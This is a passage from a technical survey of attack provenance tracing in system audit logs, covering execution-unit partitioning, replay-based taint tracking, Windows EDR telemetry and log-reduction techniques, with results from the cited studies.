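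BEEP and MPI treat a whole process as one unit when they can't split the program. This keeps the real links but also brings back the false ones. Ma and colleagues expect this to be a small problem for malware, since much of it doesn't run for long. It is more serious for a busy program that nobody has prepared for splitting, such as the backup program in the browser example.

A compromised program may misreport its unit boundaries. *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* (Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking these boundaries against additional evidence of what the program did, including a record from the processor's built-in tracing feature. In tests on 14 programs, a Linux prototype called MARSARA preserved all the links that belonged to the attacks and reintroduced at most 2.82% of the false dependencies. Its average overhead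 was 8.7%, several times what Lee and colleagues measured for BEEP without such checks.

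## Finding execution units without changing the program

BEEP and MPI can only split a program after someone has modified it, which many organisations can't do. Altering commercial Windows software may not be legal, and even where it is, someone has to repeat BEEP's training after each update. The alternative is to leave the program unchanged and infer from outside where one execution unit ends and the next begins. Researchers have tried to do this using the order of system calls, the messages a program writes to its own log, clicks in its user interface, and the login session it runs in.

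### Learning a program's event patterns

*Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free Security Audit Logging for Windows* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2015), published two years before MPI, describes a method that uses stack traces to find execution units. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when an event occurred, from outermost to innermost, and the Windows logging system can store one with every event. If a program has an event-handling loop, all events inside the loop share the same outer functions. The method first removes start-up and shutdown events, which it recognises because they are the same in two different runs. It then finds the innermost program function that the remaining traces have in common and looks for the loop there.

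It then disassembles that function and works out the orders in which one pass through the loop can make its calls. In a file server, for example, a pass that serves a download follows this pattern, where the star means "any number of times":

$$\text{read command} \cdot \text{open file} \cdot (\text{read file} \cdot \text{send data})^{*} \cdot \text{close file}$$

The method splits a log by matching the server's events against the pattern. The pattern is complete once the server has closed the file, and the next command starts a new unit. Some calls may leave no event in the log, so the same events can sometimes fit the pattern in several ways. In that case, the method takes the longest match, which should produce units that are too large more often than too small.

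The method prepares for each program by collecting one or a few ordinary logs and analysing the binary. If it cannot disassemble the binary, it builds the pattern from the logs alone. If the analysis fails altogether, it treats the whole process as one unit, as BEEP does.

Ma and colleagues built patterns for 12 programs, including Notepad, Apache and the Chromium browser, and staged four attacks.

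| Attack | Graph without units (nodes / edges) | Graph with units (nodes / edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured web server exposes files | 173 / 204 | 10 / 10 |
| Phishing email leads to malware | 573 / 693 | 21 / 32 |
| Employee leaks a secret file | 10,222 / 20,532 | 11 / 10 |
| Spyware steals browser passwords | 9,282 / 11,244 | 9 / 8 |

All four small graphs matched what Ma and colleagues already knew about the attacks. This is good evidence that the attack paths survived, but it doesn't show how many unit boundaries were right. False dependencies could also remain inside large units. Internet Explorer's 29,969 events fell into only ten units, an average of about 3,000 events each.

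In the leak, an employee opened the secret file in one text editor, copied part of it, and pasted it into a public web page open in another. The standard Windows log doesn't record copying and pasting, so the graph of 10,222 nodes lacked the most important link. Ma and colleagues fixed this by making the Windows clipboard functions emit an extra event. They treated the clipboard as a file in which each read depends only on the latest write. The editors need no modification, but an organisation would have to install the addition on every machine.

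*MCI* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the operating system's standard audit log is switched on. The investigator can build the models after a break-in, once the owner hands over the log and copies of the programs. MCI builds them with an earlier tool called LDX, which runs a program twice and changes one input in the second run. If an output differs between the runs, it depends on that input. LDX would double the computing resources needed on a working machine, but MCI runs it only in the laboratory.

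Each MCI model consists of a sequence of system calls and the links that LDX found between them. For example, the sequence might be the calls that Vim makes when a user opens a file and copies text from it. MCI replaces the file names with placeholders and searches the victim's log for the same sequence. A match serves as an execution unit, but it is more precise because the model also specifies which call depends on which. If two matches share an event, MCI can join them into a longer chain.

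Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with an employee who copies lines from a file called `data2` in Vim, replaces them in the clipboard with lines from `data3`, and pastes those into an encrypted file. BEEP's graph includes both source files because both pieces of text passed through the same memory buffer. MCI has one model for copying without pasting and another for copying and pasting. The events for `data2` match only the model for copying without pasting. That model shares no events with the models for editing and saving the encrypted file, so MCI leaves `data2` out.

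The main difficulty is that different matches can look equally plausible. Suppose a model consists of a read from the network followed by a write to a file, and the log contains three reads and then three writes. The reads and writes can be paired in six ways, and the order alone doesn't show which is correct. MCI narrows the choice using links visible in the log, such as two calls that use the same file. MCI can also miss behaviour that didn't occur in the laboratory runs, because it has no model for it.

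Kwon and colleagues report no false or missing links for most programs. Their worst results were 8.3% false positives and 5.2% false negatives. False negatives matter more for a long trace. If each link independently had a 5.2% chance of going missing, a chain of ten links would be complete about 59% of the time.

### Using the program's own log messages

Many programs already log what they are working on. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) uses these log messages to find execution units. According to Inam and colleagues, it uses static analysis, which examines a binary without running it, to study the places where the program writes log messages. *ALchemist* (2021) also combines programs' built-in logs with the audit log.

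Suppose the backup program from the browser example adds a line to its own log after each file it copies. Here is the start of the combined record:

| Time | Event in the audit log | Message in the program's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backup program reads `report` | |
| 2 | Backup program sends data to the server | |
| 3 | | "copied report" |
| 4 | Backup program reads `tool` | |
| 5 | Backup program sends data to the server | |
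| 6 | | "copied tool" |

Using only the audit log, a tracer would link the data sent at time 5 to both files. Static analysis shows that the program writes "copied" in only one place, at the end of its copying loop, so each "copied" message marks the end of a unit. The first unit contains the events at times 1 and 2, and the second contains those at 4 and 5. With the events divided this way, the tracer links the data sent at time 5 only to `tool`.

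The point in the loop where the program writes the message matters. If the tracer wrongly treated "copied report" as the start of a unit, it would attach that message to the events that copied `tool`. An analyst who searched for `report` would then find the events for `tool`.

One message per file therefore removes as many false dependencies as modifying the backup program to mark each copy as a unit. If the program wrote only "1,000 files copied" at the end of the run, or if an administrator had set it to log only errors, the whole run would remain one unit. If a program copies several files at once, the tracer must also work out which thread wrote each message.

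### Using clicks, tabs and emails

Audit logs are especially hard to interpret for desktop programs such as browsers. *UIScope* (2020) matches system calls to user interface events and to the individual buttons or windows involved. If a user clicks "Save attachment" and the mail program then writes a file, the click and the write can belong to the same unit. This requires recording interface events alongside the audit log. It presumably helps little with servers, which often have no interface, or with a desktop program's background work. Inam and colleagues suggest that events from middleware (the layer between applications and the operating system, for example on Android phones) could mark units in a similar way, but they know of no study of dependency explosion there.

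*ProPatrol* identifies user tasks from the audit log itself. Its units are websites in Google Chrome, emails in Thunderbird and chat windows in Pidgin. Beforehand, someone repeats an action, such as opening a tab, many times, and the tool finds the longest sequence of system calls common to all the recordings. That sequence marks the start of a new unit wherever it appears in a log. A similar sequence marks a switch back to an existing unit.

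The markers that identify an execution unit depend on how the program works. Chrome normally runs each website in a separate process, which sends its file and network requests to a central process. ProPatrol assigns the central process's activity to the website whose process last contacted it. Thunderbird keeps all emails in one file, so the position it reads from identifies the email. Pidgin keeps a separate file for each conversation, so the file identifies the conversation.

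In tests with five staged attacks, *ProPatrol* identified the correct website, email or chat every time and slowed the system by less than 2%. All five attacks began with a user action, as the method assumes. It also assumes that only one unit is active at a time. If two Chrome tabs are loading together, the central process could still be working for one when it receives a message from the other, and ProPatrol might attribute the work to the wrong site. The method doesn't work with programs that lack such compartments, so a company would have to restrict its staff to suitable browsers, mail programs and chat programs.

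### Splitting by login session

*HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) divides all the activity on a Windows machine by logon session, whereas the previous methods divide individual programs. Windows gives each successful logon a number that stays unique until the next restart, and every process runs inside one of these sessions. HADES therefore needs no training or modification for individual programs, but it needs detailed system logs from each machine and authentication logs from the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a company's network.

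The sessions are most useful for tracing between machines. Suppose an attacker steals Alice's password and uses it from her workstation to reach the company's mail server, which Alice also uses. A trace based only on account names would combine her work with the attacker's. HADES looks up the workstation session that started each server session and follows only that one.

In one of its tests, linking machines at every network connection would have created 7,364 links on the mail server after a day's operation. Linking them at every logon would have created 479, and the attack itself used 4. Some of the other links were probably real and came from ordinary users' work, but a trace through that server could still enter a large amount of unrelated activity.

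But session numbers aren't always reliable. If a user closes a remote desktop window without logging out, the session keeps running. When an attacker later logs in with the user's password, Windows reopens that session and records the attacker's actions under the old number. HADES uses the times when the attacker connected and disconnected to give those actions a new number. It also reassigns numbers for some remote commands and web requests. Liu and colleagues worked out these rules through extensive testing because Windows is closed-source and the available documentation didn't cover them.

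HADES was tested on three simulated attacks, each involving three or four Windows machines. Its first stage, which looks for unusual logons, found all three attacks but also raised between 60 and 156 false alarms per test. After tracing the sessions and scoring the results, HADES was left with two false alarms in two of the tests and none in the third. This is a best case, because the cut-off was the score of the real attack, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. The figures measure how well HADES detects attacks, so they don't give an error rate for its links.

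The method covers only machines in the company's Windows domain. A session can also last all day and contain a busy browser, in which case the browser's false dependencies remain. The researchers therefore suggest combining logon sessions with methods that split individual programs.

### Tracing Windows endpoint telemetry

Most of these methods assume a detailed audit log, but companies more often keep endpoint telemetry, the condensed event stream from a commercial security product. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (2026), Liu, Inam and colleagues tested whether provenance tracing still works on telemetry from one such product, Carbon Black. Carbon Black records when a process first accesses a file, a network connection or an entry in the registry (the Windows database of settings), and when the process exits. It doesn't record the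 individual reads and writes that follow the first access, or when the access ends.

The missing events make the time rule much weaker. Suppose process 1 opens file A and writes to it, then opens file B and reads it. Process 2 later opens A and reads it. A full audit log records that process 1 wrote to A before it read B, so nothing from B could have reached process 2 through A. The telemetry records only the three opens and their order. The tracer can't rule out that process 1 wrote to A again after reading B, so it has to include B.

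Liu, Inam and colleagues therefore assign the interval $[t, \infty)$ to a data access that starts at time $t$. If a process involved exits at time $u$, they shorten the interval to $[t, u]$. In a backward trace, King and Chen's rule for long events lowers the threshold only when an event ended before that threshold, so with open-ended intervals the threshold doesn't fall as the trace moves back through a chain of data accesses. The trace can still exclude an access that began after the point of interest, but it can't use the order of earlier accesses.

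The problem emerged during work on an earlier dataset, which gave each access a single point in time. Forward traces from the start of an attack usually worked, but backward traces from the damage failed because they missed real dependencies. The open-ended intervals preserve those dependencies but also introduce many more false ones.

Windows adds a second problem because many of its system services run as ordinary programs, so a request to the operating system often appears in the log as communication between two processes. On Linux, the kernel would handle much of this without adding a node to the graph. In the researchers' 2024 test, one Windows service process had links to more than 1,900 other processes, while the most connected Linux process had links to 507. Windows also logs access to settings in the registry. One Windows process had links to over 290,000 files and registry entries,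 compared with fewer than 8,000 for any Linux process.

### The six-machine test

The test ran from 19 April to 10 May 2024. Four graduate students used Windows 10 workstations as their main computers. The workstations were connected to a Linux file server and a Windows domain controller. After about a week and a half of normal use, another student began an attack modelled on the Carbanak hacking group's methods. The attacker broke into one workstation on 30 April, used the file server to reach the domain controller by 2 May, and attacked the other three workstations between 7 and 10 May. The four students kept working throughout.

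For each machine, the researchers used the attacker's notes to mark where the attack entered and what it affected. They then traced forward from the entry points and backward from the effects, and kept only what appeared in both traces. This gave a graph of 33 nodes and 53 edges for the Linux file server, but 3,173 nodes and 6,360 edges for the Windows domain controller.

The researchers attribute this difference to Windows because they consider the two servers' workloads roughly comparable. Windows probably explains part of it, since the Windows processes had many more connections. But the domain controller also authenticated every workstation's accounts and handled name lookups for the network, and the attacker did different things on each server. Comparing only two machines isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

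To make the Windows graphs smaller, the researchers applied four heuristics:

- They ignored 80 Windows services that communicate with many processes but don't pass information between them. One example is the antivirus engine, which contacts every process.
- Some services do pass information on, such as File Explorer and the service that checks logons. For these, the tracer follows only links within two seconds of the event that led it there.
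- They merged files and registry entries with similar names, after replacing random-looking parts such as identification numbers with a standard label.
- They removed files and registry entries that only one process had accessed.

The table gives the number of edges left after applying three of these heuristics separately and after applying all four together. On its own, merging similar names reduced the number of nodes but left the edge counts unchanged.

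| Windows machine | Original graph | 80 services ignored | Two-second limit | Single-process data removed | All four | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain controller | 6,360 | 1,013 | 4,847 | 1,139 | 478 | 92.5% |
| Workstation 1 | 12,930 | 12,453 | 12,041 | 1,689 | 316 | 97.6% |
| Workstation 2 | 11,210 | 2,435 | 6,415 | 854 | 249 | 97.8% |
| Workstation 3 | 47,793 | 8,846 | 44,361 | 9,932 | 1,154 | 97.6% |
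| Workstation 4 | 11,258 | 2,604 | 9,880 | 2,669 | 999 | 91.1% |

The 91% to 98% reduction doesn't measure how many false dependencies the heuristics removed, because it also counts the removal of data that only one process accessed. Such data can't carry information to another process, so removing it mostly simplifies the graph. On workstation 1, removing this data alone eliminated 87% of the edges, while ignoring the 80 services eliminated less than 4%. On the other four machines, ignoring the services eliminated 77% to 84%, which is better evidence that false links through Windows services were a large part of the problem there.

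Removing single-process data would also remove a file that an attacker has planted but no other process has opened yet. The two-second limit could cut a real link if a service takes longer to act. Lee and colleagues had already found with Firefox that the connection closest in time to a file write can be the wrong one. Liu, Inam and colleagues found that two seconds was enough to keep the attacks connected in their data, but other systems may need a different limit.

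Much of the work depended on human judgement. To choose the 80 services, the researchers ranked processes by how many others they communicated with and kept only those stored in trusted system folders. They read the Windows documentation for each service to check that separate exchanges with it were independent and that an exchange couldn't pass information to a file, connection or other data. They also compared the filtered graphs with the attack timeline and confirmed that every attack step was still present and connected.

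That check is reassuring, but the researchers developed and evaluated the heuristics on the same attack. The graphs were also still hard to read in places. Workstation 3's graph still had 527 nodes, and its original graph was too large for their software to draw. Update programs from Google and Adobe remained in some graphs. The researchers had limited the filter to system services because an attacker would need higher privileges to tamper with them.

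Liu and colleagues suspect that Carbon Black is close to the best case for provenance tracing, so other security products may be harder to work with. CrowdStrike's product has 58 event types for writing different kinds of files, but apparently none for reading a file or registry entry. An investigator who uses it may have to rely mainly on records of which process started which.

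## Following data inside the program by replay and taint tracking

Execution units limit the conservative assumption but don't remove it. A file saved during a page load that used eight connections still has eight possible sources. To find the real one, an investigator has to follow the data through the program's memory. Taint tracking does this by labeling each piece of incoming data and updating the labels as the program's instructions run.

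### How the labels spread

A taint tracker needs a list of sources (where labelled data enters, such as a file read), a list of sinks (where the tool checks for labels, such as a network send), and rules for what happens in between. When an instruction copies a value, the copy gets the same labels. When an instruction combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. If $T(x)$ is the set of labels on $x$ and the program computes $z = x + y$, then

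$$T(z) = T(x) \cup T(y).$$

Here is a program that reads two files and sends one message:

| Step | What the program does | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a number from `contract` into $x$ | $x$: `contract` |
| 2 | Reads a number from `prices` into $y$ | $y$: `prices` |
| 3 | Stores $x + y$ in $z$ | $z$: `contract`, `prices` |
| 4 | Sets $x$ to 0 | $x$: none |
| 5 | Sends $y$ over the network | Message: `prices` |

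The audit log contains only steps 1, 2 and 5, so a tracer that relies on it would link the message to both files. The labels show that only data from `prices` left the machine. If each byte has its own label, the labels also show which part of the file left.

Taint tracking is slow because nearly every instruction needs extra work to look up and store labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HardTaint*, cite overheads of 400% to 3,000%. Faster designs still add 172% to 310% on standard processor benchmarks. A company would have to slow down every machine all day to collect details it needs only after a break-in.

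### RAIN: record first, track later

RAIN, a Linux tool that Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017) presented in *Rain*, postpones taint tracking until someone investigates. While a program runs at close to full speed, RAIN saves every input that can vary between runs, including file and network data, random numbers, clock readings and the order in which threads take turns. A program given the same inputs executes the same instructions, so an investigator can later replay it on another machine with taint tracking switched on.

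Replaying everything would take too long, so RAIN uses the coarse provenance graph to decide what to replay. It runs an ordinary backward or forward trace from the point of interest, or looks for paths between two points. For each process on the trace, it checks whether the input arrived before the output left. If so, RAIN replays the process up to the last relevant write, tracking taint only from the first relevant read onward.

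Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an attack based on StrongPity, a 2016 campaign that used compromised file-transfer and archiving tools. A finance manager has a file-transfer extension in Firefox, and an update to it installs a backdoor. She later learns that Firefox has been sending data to the attacker's site. The investigation then goes as follows:

1. The backward trace from the site reaches Firefox, which had read `report.doc` and `errors.zip`. Either could have leaked.
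2. A text editor wrote `report.doc` and also read a contract, but it read the contract after the write. RAIN rules out this link without a replay.
3. RAIN replays Firefox with taint tracking. Only data from `errors.zip` reached the site, so it drops `report.doc`.
4. The compression program Gzip created `errors.zip` after reading a contract and `loss.csv`. A replay of Gzip shows that only `loss.csv` went into the archive.

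Ji and colleagues also staged a version of this attack and four attacks from the DARPA exercises, and ran three traces for each. The table gives the share of possible dependencies that were false, before and after replay. The last two columns cover one trace per attack, between two chosen points.

| Attack | Length of recording | False before replay | False after replay | Process groups replayed | Analysis time |
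|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through Firefox | 3 h 2 min | 56–69% | 0% | 34 of 720 | 51 min |
| Network scan | 2 h 38 min | 67–85% | 0–23% | 13 of 138 | 24 min |
| Stolen screenshots | 1 h 13 min | 77–91% | 0% | 5 of 99 | 6 min |
| Spying by camera | 39 min | 30–44% | 0% | 19 of 141 | 18 min |
| Spying by microphone | 30 min | 29–48% | 0% | 11 of 310 | 16 min |

RAIN removed every false dependency in 13 of the 15 traces, and the coarse graph let it skip about 94% of the replays. But only one of the five analysis times is within the ten minutes that Ying and colleagues consider optimal for an investigation, even though the times assume that all the replays run in parallel.

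RAIN's recording slowed processor benchmarks by 3.2% on average, or 5.4% for programs running on four cores at once. Programs that mainly read and write data slowed more, by up to 50% in tests such as copying a large archive or compiling a library. A desktop computer produced 2.5 to 4 GB of recordings and logs per day, several times the figure Yang and colleagues give for an enterprise host. Much of this is file and network data that RAIN keeps for replay.

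### RTAG: several machines at once

RAIN treats every other computer as a black box. Tracing a theft through several machines requires passing labels across the network, which makes it hard to order the replays. In a remote login, for example, the client and server exchange many messages, and the labels on each reply depend on the labels on the message before it. The two replays would have to keep stopping to wait for each other.

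RTAG, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*, solves this with placeholder labels. Each replay assigns local labels to its incoming data and tracks which ones reach which outputs. The replays can therefore run at the same time, and RTAG fills in the true origins afterwards.

One of the test attacks, GitPwnd, hides stolen data in the traffic of Git, a program that developers use to share code. Malicious code on the victim's computer copies secrets into a file called `results`, which Git sends to a server. One replay shows that `results` contains a private key, and another shows that data from `results` went to the server. RTAG combines these findings to trace the key's full route. The attacker reuses `results` for other secrets, so RTAG also numbers the successive versions of each byte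 to distinguish the key from a password file copied later.

Placeholders also save memory. A label that is unique across all machines takes 208 bits, because it identifies the computer, the file and the position in the file. If a replay tracks only ten bytes, four bits are enough to tell them apart, although in practice RTAG uses at least one byte per label.

RTAG's results matched the known data flows in all 15 traces across six attack scenarios. Running the replays in parallel took 64% to 92% less time than running them one after another. The backward trace for GitPwnd, for example, replayed 27 processes in 113 seconds. In the largest test, RTAG followed a malicious file through a file-sharing network of 12 computers. All 12 were running RTAG, which an investigator can't expect of machines outside her organisation.

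### PalanTír: using the processor's own trace

Replay needs special recording software on each machine. RAIN, for example, adds a kernel module and modifies the standard C library that most Linux programs use. Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022) also object that recording can slow programs with many threads unacceptably, although RAIN's four-core result suggests that this isn't always true. Their tool, PalanTír, uses Intel Processor Trace, a feature of many Intel processors that records which way a program goes at each branch. With this record and a copy of the program, PalanTír can reconstruct the sequence of instructions without running the program again.

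Tracking labels through billions of instructions would still be slow, so PalanTír does part of the work in advance. It analyses each program once and keeps only the functions that could carry data from an input system call to an output system call. On average, this excludes 85% of the program. It then divides the rest into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and summarises what each block does to the labels. A summary might record that register A ends up with the labels registers B and C had at the start. During an investigation, PalanTír looks up the summary for each block that ran. It also matches, in order, the system calls in the processor trace to those in the audit log, to attach the results to the right edges of the provenance graph.

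In one test, an administrator downloaded many software packages with a single run of the download program wget, and one package contained a malicious script. An ordinary backward trace led to 101 network requests, and PalanTír identified the one that delivered the script.

Zeng and colleagues compared PalanTír with the taint-tracking engine behind RTAG on seven programs from four staged attacks. Both found the right sources and effects every time. PalanTír took between 0.2 and 18 seconds per program, 77% to 96% faster than RTAG's engine. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the sources and effects of the staged attacks, so they don't measure the error rate across all the links in a day's activity.

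PalanTír slowed common Linux programs by 3.7% on average and processor benchmarks by 4.5%, compared with running the standard audit log alone. Its main drawback is the storage it needs. Tracing every process on one server produced 98 to 112 GB a day, at least 25 times as much as RAIN produced on a desktop. An organisation can delete the traces once PalanTír has analysed them, or trace only the programs most likely to cause dependency explosion. Tracing only those programs leaves the investigator without instruction-level detail for anything else the attacker used.

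PalanTír also can't handle programs with a graphical interface or code that a program generates as it runs, which is how browsers normally execute JavaScript, so it can't help with the browser example. To keep the advance analysis manageable, it follows each loop only twice and ignores some deeply nested function calls, which could make it miss real links. It also treats all the items in an array as one item, which could create false links.

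HardTaint, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, uses the same processor feature with about 9% overhead. It records selected data values as well as branches, and a second machine analyses them within about half a second. But it must rewrite each program to record those values, so it has the same maintenance burden as BEEP. Its accuracy tests involved detecting eight known software vulnerabilities, not investigating break-ins.

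### Influence through decisions

Labels follow data that a program copies or calculates with, but data can also influence an output through a decision. Suppose a program reads a secret answer, writes 1 if the answer is "yes", and writes 0 otherwise. The output reveals the secret, although the program never copied it. Table lookup is similar, because the input determines only which entry the program reads. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) names table lookup and data compression as difficult cases for taint tracking. Compression is common in data theft, and the attacker in RAIN's worked example sends out a compressed file.

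One remedy is to pass labels through decisions too, so that if labelled data determines whether an instruction runs, the instruction's result gets the same labels. Applying this rule everywhere can bring back the conservative assumption that every output depends on every earlier input. For example, suppose a server handles messages in a loop until one of them tells it to stop. It handles the tenth message only because none of the first nine was a stop command, so its output for the tenth also gets the labels of the first nine.

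Tools therefore have to choose which decisions pass labels on. Including too many spreads labels to unrelated data, which researchers call over-tainting, while including too few loses real links. According to *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025), *DTA++* passes labels through decisions only in a few selected cases. Many tools still ignore decisions altogether. *Mystra* (2026), which looks for vulnerabilities in software packages, leaves them out because tracking them has no demonstrated benefit for the vulnerabilities it targets and made an earlier tool 36.7 times slower.

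In the network scan from RAIN's tests, the attacker's program read a file of network settings and used it to decide which computers to contact. RAIN found this link because it passes labels through some decisions, but the same rule caused the false dependencies that remained in two of the traces for that attack.

### Recording before the attack

RAIN, RTAG and PalanTír can only examine what they recorded, so they have to be running before the attacker arrives. MCI, by contrast, can work from a standard audit log after the break-in. Organisations also have to keep the recordings for as long as an attack might go unnoticed. Zeng and colleagues mention the SolarWinds attack, which went undetected for more than nine months. Here is what nine months would require for one computer, based on the daily figures in each paper:

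| Tool | Data per day | Data for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| BEEP | 0.7 GB | About 190 GB |
| RAIN | 2.5–4 GB | 0.7–1.1 TB |
| PalanTír, keeping all processor traces | 98–112 GB | 27–30 TB |

The workloads differed, so these figures are only a rough guide. Meeting RAIN's requirement looks practical for selected machines, but keeping PalanTír's traces for that long probably isn't.

### When the extra precision is worth it

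In the browser example, execution units already remove 9,800 of the 10,150 false dependencies, so taint tracking could remove only the other 350. An analyst tracing the origin of a malicious file can often check eight connections by hand, especially if seven belong to well-known websites.

Taint tracking is more useful when one unit reads many sensitive files and sends something out. Units can't show which file leaked, and a company may need to know whether it has lost one contract or all of them. Taint tracking also helps when an attacker has taken over a program, because its unit boundaries may then be unreliable. RTAG traced data correctly through two attacks that exploited memory errors in ssh, a remote-login program, and RAIN can detect when incoming data has changed which code a program runs.

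I think these tools are best used on a small number of machines that hold valuable data or accept outside connections. Even there, an investigator should start with the coarse graph or execution units and replay only the processes where the remaining ambiguity matters. She also can't learn from replay which browser tab or user a piece of data belonged to, so Ji and colleagues see it as a complement to methods such as MPI.

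## Shrinking the log and what is lost

Even without replay recordings, an audit log takes a lot of storage. Inam and colleagues cite rates of 1 to 33 GB per machine per day, and say that commercial products often have room for only a few months of logs, or even a few days. Evidence of a slow attack can therefore disappear before anyone looks for it. Log reduction removes or merges events so that the same storage covers a longer period. It addresses the volume of data, which is a separate problem from false dependencies. The techniques differ mainly in how they decide that an event isn't needed.

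### Dead ends and start-up files

Programs create many temporary files and soon delete them. If no other process read such a file, it can't have carried information to the rest of the system, so a tool called LogGC removes its events from the log. Lee, in *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, compares this to garbage collection, the way some programming languages free memory that a program can no longer reach. Lee reports that LogGC shrinks logs by an order of magnitude without making investigations less accurate.

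LogGC keeps a deleted file's events if a second process used the file. Without this rule, it would erase the evidence of a script that downloads malware, runs it and deletes it. Nothing on the machine can use a closed network connection again, so its events may seem safe to delete, but an attacker may have sent stolen data through it. According to Inam and colleagues, the original LogGC removed activity on closed connections, so it could destroy the main evidence of a data theft.

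LogGC also needs execution units to work well. Hossain, Wang and colleagues point out in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* that LogGC saves little when the log comes only from the operating system. This is probably because, under the conservative assumption, most of a long-running process's events appear to affect something later, so few can be deleted.

*Node-Merge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) deals with files that a program loads when it starts, often dozens of libraries that no process ever modifies. Its system, NodeMerge, learns which files a program always loads together and replaces them with a single node. If a program loads 40 libraries and starts 1,000 times, 40,000 read events become 1,000. As with hiding libraries from a trace, this is safe only while the files don't change.

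### Repeats that carry nothing new

A program that saves a large file may make hundreds of write calls, and the log has an entry for each. Causality-preserving reduction (CPR), which *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* introduced, removes a repeated event if it can't have carried any new information. Here is an example with one process:

| Time | Event | Does CPR keep it? | Reason |
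|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process reads A | Yes | New input |
| 2 | Process writes B | Yes | Could carry data from A |
| 3 | Process writes B | No | The process has read nothing since its last write to B |
| 4 | Process reads C | Yes | New input |
| 5 | Process writes B | Yes | Could carry data from C |

The data written at time 3 may be completely different from the data written at time 2, but the log doesn't contain the data. The conservative assumption links both writes to the same inputs, so the second write adds no new dependencies to the trace. If CPR also removed the write at time 5, a backward trace from B would miss C.

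Many programs alternate between reading and writing, which limits what CPR can remove. A program that copies file A to file B piece by piece reads from A, writes to B, and repeats. There is always a read between two writes, so CPR keeps every event. When Hossain and colleagues re-implemented CPR and ran it on five sets of logs, it reduced the number of events by an average factor of only 1.8.

### Events that leave the ancestors unchanged

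Hossain and colleagues' own method, dependence-preserving reduction (DPR), uses the whole graph to decide whether an event is redundant. In the copying example, nothing modifies A between the reads, so the second read can't add a dependency that the first didn't. DPR can therefore merge all the reads into one event and all the writes into another.

Let $\text{Anc}(v,t)$ be the set of nodes that a backward trace from node $v$ at time $t$ reaches. Full DPR (F-DPR), one of the method's two versions, removes an event only if doing so leaves $\text{Anc}(v,t)$ unchanged for every node and time. It also preserves the results of forward traces that start when their starting node gains a new ancestor. Hossain and colleagues argue that these are the only moments that matter, because a file or process can't become compromised without receiving something.

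Source DPR (S-DPR) preserves only the sources, which are nodes with nothing leading into them, such as network connections and files that existed before logging began. An investigator typically traces back to a source and then forward from it, so Hossain and colleagues consider the links between other nodes less important. S-DPR keeps a set $\text{Src}(v)$ of the sources that could have influenced each node. It removes an event that carries information from $u$ to $v$ if

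$$\text{Src}(u) \subseteq \text{Src}(v).$$

This rule can remove a true link. In an example adapted from Hossain and colleagues, three processes read a file called `orders`, which is the only source, and each then writes to a new file called `summary`.

| Time | Event | Sources of `summary` before the event | Does S-DPR keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | P1, P2 and P3 read `orders` | None | Yes, all three |
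| 4 | P1 writes `summary` | None | Yes |
| 5 | P2 writes `summary` | `orders` | No |
| 6 | P3 writes `summary` | `orders` | No |

Suppose P3 is malicious and its write corrupted `summary`. In the reduced log, a backward trace from `summary` leads to P1 and `orders`, so the investigator finds the right source but suspects P1 instead of P3. A forward trace from `orders` would show P3 among the processes that read it, but not that P3 wrote to `summary`. F-DPR would keep all three writes because each one adds a process to the ancestors of `summary`.

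Both versions remove only reads, writes and the loading of code, and keep events such as process starts, deletions and renames. On the five sets of logs, from two desktop computers in a DARPA exercise and three laboratory servers, F-DPR reduced the number of events by an average factor of 7 and S-DPR by 9.2. Many events on the Linux systems could be merged because programs often opened the same file more than once and read or wrote it several times after each opening. With F-DPR and a compact way of storing the graph, two weeks of activity on a Linux desktop (72.6 million events) fitted into 111 MB of memory.

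### Techniques that accept some errors

CPR's developers also proposed a more aggressive technique, PCAR (process-centric causality approximation reduction). When a process makes a burst of system calls, PCAR merges repeated events even if new input arrived between them.

Suppose a process writes B at time 2, reads C at time 3, and writes B again at time 5. Another process reads B at time 4. Data from C can't have reached the second process through B, because the first process didn't write to B between times 3 and 4. If PCAR merges the two writes into one event that lasts from time 2 to time 5, the tracer can no longer rule out that flow, and the graph gains a false dependency.

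LogApprox merges files instead of events. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, designed it to simplify routine file activity while keeping unusual activity intact. For each process, it groups files whose folder paths differ in at most one folder name and whose own names are at least 70% similar. The similarity of two names is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longer name} - \text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer name}},$$

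where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. For example, `report1.tmp` and `report2.tmp` have 11 characters each and differ by one edit, so they are 91% similar. LogApprox replaces both names with a pattern such as `report*.tmp` and then applies CPR as if they were one file. It leaves process and network events alone. File activity made up about 89% of the events in Michael and colleagues' data, and LogApprox removed 65% of one DARPA log and 42% of another.

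Merging files can also create false dependencies. If an attacker's process writes to `report1.tmp` and an unrelated program reads `report2.tmp`, the program may appear to depend on the attacker after the two files are merged. Michael and colleagues expect this to be rare because most of the groups they saw contained temporary files, settings or libraries, which don't usually carry information from one process to another.

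Winnower was built for cloud services that run hundreds or thousands of copies of the same application. The copies behave almost identically, so Winnower learns a compact model of their shared behaviour and stores it instead of the separate graphs. An investigator can still see what the copies have in common, but loses some detail about each one.

### Logging outputs and labelling inputs

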